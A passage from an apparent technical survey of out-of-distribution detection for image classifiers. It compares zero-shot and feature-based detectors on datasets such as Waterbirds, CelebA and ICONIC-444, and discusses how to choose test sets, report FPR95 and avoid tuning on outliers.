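The ranking of detectors can also change with the ID data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven zero-shot detectors, which compare an image with the names of the ID classes. They used CLIP on 17 ID datasets and repeated much of the comparison with two other image-text models. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. The best detector varied even among tests that used the same outliers and differed only in their ID data.

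They explain this with two quantities. Let ℓ_c be the similarity between the image and the name of class c:

level = max ℓ_c

sharpness = max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c

Suppose there are three classes. One image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The first has the higher level, but both have a sharpness of about 0.07. MCM gives both images the same score because it applies a softmax to the similarities, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the softmax. MaxLogit scores the first image higher because it uses the largest similarity itself.

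The better detector depends on which quantity separates the ID images from the outliers. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, level separates them almost perfectly, and FPR95 is 2% for MaxLogit and 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1k, sharpness is more useful, and FPR95 is 72.7% for MaxLogit and 60.0% for MCM. On satellite images, MCM is close to chance because even the ID images don't clearly match any class name.

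Some zero-shot detectors also use a list of words for things outside the ID classes. NegLabel picks WordNet words that are unlike the class names and rejects images that match them too well. De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST. The words NegLabel chose for the different datasets overlapped by about 90%, and they suited ImageNet much better than handwritten digits.

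Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar reversal when they kept the ID classes fixed and changed the outliers. They compared NegLabel's WordNet list with a list of lookalikes that GPT-5.4 wrote for each ImageNet class. The table shows the average FPR95 for eight image-text models.

| Outliers | WordNet list | Lookalike list |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% |
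| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% |

A developer who chose the list using the plants would get 16 points more error on the harder set. Giving the models the correct names of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers reduced the error to 13.8%. The models can therefore separate most of these objects from the ID classes, but a developer wouldn't know the names in advance.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a way to make the choice of detector matter less. They convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three, so an image has to look typical on all three to count as ID. In a weighted average over five tasks, this lowered MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. They developed the method on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so these gains may be somewhat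 overstated.

### Industrial images on a single background

The *ICONIC-444* dataset contains 3.1 million photographs of small objects in 444 classes, taken by a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. Each object falls past a camera in front of a blue light. The classifiers learn to distinguish types of almond, wheat, other kernels or food in general. A detector for such a machine has to reject foreign material without discarding good food.

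Krumpl and colleagues use other foods as near outliers and non-food objects, such as glass and stones, as far outliers. A third group, which they call extreme, contains images from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for some of their 22 methods, averaged over four tasks and two network designs. ATS uses a network's internal activations to choose a separate softmax temperature for each image.

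| Score | Near: other food | Far: non-food objects | Extreme: Textures and other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 |
| ATS | 66.3 | 48.9 | 0.8 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

On this benchmark, a method's rank on the easy, extreme outliers is a fairly good guide to its rank on near outliers, with a correlation of 0.76 across all 22 methods. The main exception is ATS, which ranks second on extreme outliers and 18th on near ones. But the order differs from the one on ImageNet. Gram ranks first on near outliers here but was 16th of 19 in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where ASH was first. The two ASH variants tested here rank 16th and 21st. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to their uniform images, which give each class a more compact set of features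 and so favour feature-based scores.

A detector can score perfectly on unrelated photographs and still make serious errors on other images. With a ResNet-18 trained on almonds, Gram accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, both of which people recognise easily. These rates assume that the machine may discard 5% of the good food, which Krumpl and colleagues consider too much for most uses. When the threshold is set to accept 99% of ID images, Gram's average error on non-food objects rises from 19.8% to 36.9%.

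The near and far objects appear on the same blue background as the training images, so they meet Ming and colleagues' definition of spurious outliers, even though the background doesn't indicate any particular class. Gram and ATS make far fewer errors once the background changes too, while MSP barely improves and energy gets worse. This fits Zhang and Ranganath's account that feature-based scores respond to the background even if the classifier doesn't use it. But the extreme photographs also differ in camera, scale and subject, so putting the same wood pellets on a different background would be a clearer test of the background's effect.

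Most near-OOD sets, including Fi-ImageNet-1k, don't control the surroundings in this way. A good result on them is evidence that a detector can handle similar objects, but it doesn't show that the detector would reject a boat on a lake.

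## Choosing a set of tests and reporting the scores

A good set of tests covers the mistakes that would matter in use, which depend on the task. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle, which is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes but not for one that recognises objects. By the same reasoning, a detector for the bird classifier should reject a boat on a lake and accept a duck in a kitchen, but the usual unrelated sets don't test for either.

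### A plan for the waterbird classifier

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on birds pasted onto water and land scenes from Places, and now has to choose a detector. Four checks should come before any detector scores:

- Resize every test set from its original files with the same method, and run a pixel-value or smoothness baseline on it.
- Look through 300 random images from each unrelated set for birds, water and woodland. If there are none, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images in the set contain any.
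- Make sure that no outliers went into fitting the detector.
- Measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination of bird and background. Low accuracy on waterbirds over land is an early sign that the classifier relies on the background.

Two unrelated sets, SVHN and the seven mostly indoor scene types in LSUN, are enough to start with. iSUN resembles LSUN and may include lakes and forests, so it would add little. SVHN's 32×32 images need enlarging for a classifier of ordinary photographs, though, and a detector might reject them just because they are blurry.

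The developer can build the other sets from Places, using scenes that did not appear in training and pasting objects onto them in the same way as the training birds. The table shows the share of each set that each of three imaginary detectors would accept. One scores only the background, one scores only the object, and one checks only whether the image has the style and processing of the training images. Each accepts 95% of ID images.

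| Test set | Background only | Object only | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor scenes from LSUN | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor scenes from Places | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Empty water and land scenes from Places | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Boats and cars on water and land | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| The same boats and cars indoors | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Known birds indoors (should be accepted) | 0% | 95% | 95% |

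All three detectors get perfect results on SVHN and LSUN. A low error on these sets rules out only a severe failure, like that of the likelihood models that assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training data. A high error is more informative because it is reason enough to drop the detector.

If a real detector accepts many empty lakes but few indoor scenes from Places, the shared source can't be the main reason for its errors. The boats and cars are necessary because a detector that only checks for something in the foreground would reject the empty scenes and still accept a boat. If the detector accepts boats on lakes but rejects them indoors, the familiar background is probably responsible. If it accepts them in both settings, its features may not separate boats from birds.

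The known birds test for the opposite mistake. A detector that rejects most ducks in kitchens is relying on the background, even if it does well on pictures of house numbers. Pasted pictures are artificial, so the developer should also collect a few hundred real photographs of boats on water.

### Means, separate scores and the worst set

Papers usually summarise several test sets by their mean FPR95. They could instead report the worst set, the one with the highest FPR95. The choice matters for the hair-colour classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on CelebA. The table gives three summaries of their FPR95 results, in per cent, for the three non-spurious sets and the bald men.

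| Score | Mean of the four sets | Mean of spurious and non-spurious averages | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 40.5 | 78.8 |
| Gram | 22.6 | 42.2 | 81.2 |
| Energy | 28.3 | 42.6 | 71.3 |
| ODIN | 28.9 | 46.3 | 81.1 |
| MSP | 37.9 | 53.2 | 83.7 |

Gram's mean error over the four sets is almost six points lower than energy's, although it accepts bald men ten points more often. The mean weights each set equally, which is equivalent to assuming that one outlier in four is spurious. If more than 52% of the outliers were spurious, energy would have a lower overall error than Gram, and above about 61% it would have the lowest error of the five detectors. A developer who knows roughly what mix to expect should weight the sets to match.

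An unweighted mean also depends on how many easy sets a researcher includes. Adding three more sets as easy as the existing non-spurious ones would lower the Mahalanobis score's mean from 21.4% to 13.2% without any change to the detector.

Recent results show the same problem on standard benchmarks. Hassan and colleagues combined their method with DICE, an earlier method that ignores the less important weights in a network's last layer. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the combination had an average FPR95 of 33.0% over six sets, compared with 60.6% for energy. On Places, however, it was slightly worse than energy, at 79.5% against 77.1%. Sets such as cropped LSUN, where its FPR95 was 2.6%, lowered its average considerably.

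*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) averages the scores within each of three groups of test sets (near, far and extreme) and then averages the groups. Its detector, PRISM, joins features from several layers into one vector and measures how far that vector departs from the ID data. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PRISM has a better mean FPR95 than the relative Mahalanobis score (35.4% against 47.7%), but it does worse on SSB-hard (82.7% against 70.8%). SSB-hard makes up only a sixth of the mean, while the extreme group, which consists of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, makes up a third. The paper also reports the separate scores and discusses the SSB-hard result.

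Reporting only the worst set has problems too. On CelebA, energy accepts 71% of the spurious outliers but only 14% of the non-spurious ones, so it would tie with a detector that accepted 71% of everything. A badly labelled set can also decide the comparison. In Zohrabi and colleagues' results, the worst spurious set for all seven scores discussed earlier is the CelebA one, where it is debatable whether a bald man counts as an outlier for a "not blond" class.

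The most useful report gives the score on every test set and identifies the set with the worst score. It can also include a mean if it states the weights.

### What the scores mean in use

The Mahalanobis detector that Ming and colleagues ran on Waterbirds has an FPR95 of 0.8% on the non-spurious sets and 69% on the spurious one. Given 10,000 birds and 100 outliers, it would reject about 99 of the outliers if they were like the house numbers and indoor scenes, but only about 31 if they were like the empty lakes and forests. In both cases, it would also reject 500 of the birds.

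Outliers therefore make up about 17% of the rejected images in the easy case and 6% in the hard one. Someone checking every rejected image by hand would look at about six images per outlier in the easy case and 17 in the hard one.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With non-spurious outliers, it prevents 99 errors but rejects 500 birds, so it is worth using if accepting an outlier is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a bird. With spurious outliers, accepting one has to be more than 16 times as harmful.

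A detector looks better on a test with equal numbers of birds and outliers. With 10,000 of each, 86% of the images it rejects in the hard case would be outliers, although FPR95 and AUROC would not change. Ahmed and Courville therefore leave out AUROC, which they consider too optimistic when outliers are rare.

The 500 rejected birds may also be unevenly distributed. If 1,000 of the 10,000 birds appear on a background unusual for their class, and all 500 rejected birds are among them, the detector rejects half of that group. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC would show this, so the report should give the rejection rate for each combination of bird class and background.

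### Tuning a detector on outliers

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and choosing them with images from the test distribution makes the scores look better than they would be in use. In the best-known case, ODIN, Liang and colleagues used held-out images from each outlier set to choose among ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel shift for that set. The settings could still fit the type of image in each set, even though the test images themselves were not used to choose them.

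The effect was sometimes large. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN had an FPR95 of 8.1% on cropped LSUN when the settings came from cropped LSUN, and 13.8% when they came from any of the other six sets. Using the settings from cropped LSUN doubled the FPR95 on iSUN from 6.3% to 12.6%. The best pixel shift was zero for cropped LSUN and 0.0014 for the other sets.

Liang and colleagues' view that the choice of tuning set is unimportant holds better when the tuning and test sets are alike. ODIN's error on iSUN was 6.3% whether it was tuned on the shrunken TinyImageNet images or on iSUN itself, so tuning on one shrunken set and testing on another is not a very independent test. On cropped LSUN, where MSP had an error of 39.3%, ODIN still kept most of its advantage after the change of tuning set.

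Ahmed and Courville criticise ODIN for needing separate settings for each outlier set. A deployed detector has to use the same settings for every kind of outlier, because no one knows in advance which kind will appear.

Two protocols from 2026 limit this problem in different ways. Hassan and colleagues tune their method without real outliers. Its one setting, γ, controls how much weight the spread of a network's activations receives, and they choose it using artificial outliers made by adding random noise to ID validation images. This keeps the test sets out of the tuning, but a noisy picture of a cat still shows a known object, so the best γ for detecting noise may not be the best for detecting an unknown object, such as a boat on a lake.

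Krumpl and colleagues fit PRISM on ID data alone and use the same configuration on every benchmark. They tune the competing methods with each benchmark's official procedure, which uses validation splits of ID images and, where applicable, outliers. Any advantage from this difference should go to the competing methods.

Krumpl and colleagues may still have used the test sets to choose part of PRISM's configuration. They keep 512 dimensions of the joined features, which gave the lowest average FPR95 of the four values they compared on the test benchmarks. If they chose 512 from that comparison, the advantage was small, because the four averages lie within about two points of each other.

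One Mahalanobis detector learns from outliers how much weight to give each layer. The weights changed considerably with the outliers used for tuning, even between the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO. The detector had an average AUROC of 98.4% on three medical tasks but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

In the waterbird plan, the developer could use ID images or house numbers to choose the settings, then fix those settings before running the spurious tests. The final scores should exclude any set used for tuning.

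### Variation between training runs

In Ming and colleagues' four training runs on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the energy score's FPR95 on the spurious set had a standard deviation of 13.1 points. Assuming roughly normal variation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 53% to 95%.

More test images would hardly narrow this interval. With 1,000 images, the sampling error in FPR95 is at most about 1.6 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from training. To compare two training methods with a standard error of five points, a researcher would need about 14 runs of each. Each run should also use a new pairing of birds and backgrounds, because Zhang and Ranganath found that the pairing affects the results.

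Comparing two scores takes less compute because both can use the same trained networks. The researcher can subtract one error from the other within each run, which removes the variation the two errors share. Hassan and colleagues likewise give every score the same trained network. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining.

Random variation also exaggerates the worst-set score. If a detector had the same true error on four sets, and each measured average had an independent standard error of 6.5 points, the highest of the four would exceed the true error by about seven points on average. Publishing the score for every set and run lets readers see how much of a bad result could be due to chance.

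### The case against requiring spurious sets

Ming and colleagues urge researchers to test on spurious outliers as well as the standard benchmarks. Requiring this for every detector would be harder to justify, because most datasets have no labels for the training environments. Ming and colleagues note in the proof of Lemma 2 that data with diverse environments for a given class are often very expensive to obtain.

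A spurious test set also covers only the correlations its designers thought of. The waterbird tests use water and land backgrounds, but a classifier trained on real photographs might rely on branches, bird feeders or the blur of a telephoto lens. A detector could reject every photo of a boat on a lake and still accept one of a squirrel on a bird feeder. If every paper had to report Waterbirds results, researchers might design methods around that dataset, as they did with the standard far-OOD sets.

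Many of the available tests, such as ColorMNIST and Waterbirds, are also artificial. They let researchers vary the correlation precisely, which real photographs rarely allow, but error rates on them are poor estimates of a detector's error rates in use.

Ahmed and Courville propose a test that needs no environment labels. It leaves each class out of training in turn and uses that class as the outliers. They prefer this to a single fixed split, which might favour one method by chance. To test finer distinctions, they suggest groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider or nine kinds of snake. The outliers come from the same source as the training images and often share their surroundings, although the test doesn't control how often.

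This test requires training a new network for each held-out class. It doesn't work for the bird classifier, because removing one of its two classes leaves nothing to classify. Holding out a species of gull doesn't help either, because a gull is still a waterbird, so it isn't an outlier.

It seems more reasonable to expect a spurious test when the environments are known and foreign objects are likely to appear in them. Both are true of the waterbird classifier and of a sorting machine with a fixed background. In other cases, held-out classes are a practical substitute. Researchers who use only unrelated sets should state that they have not tested the detector on familiar surroundings.
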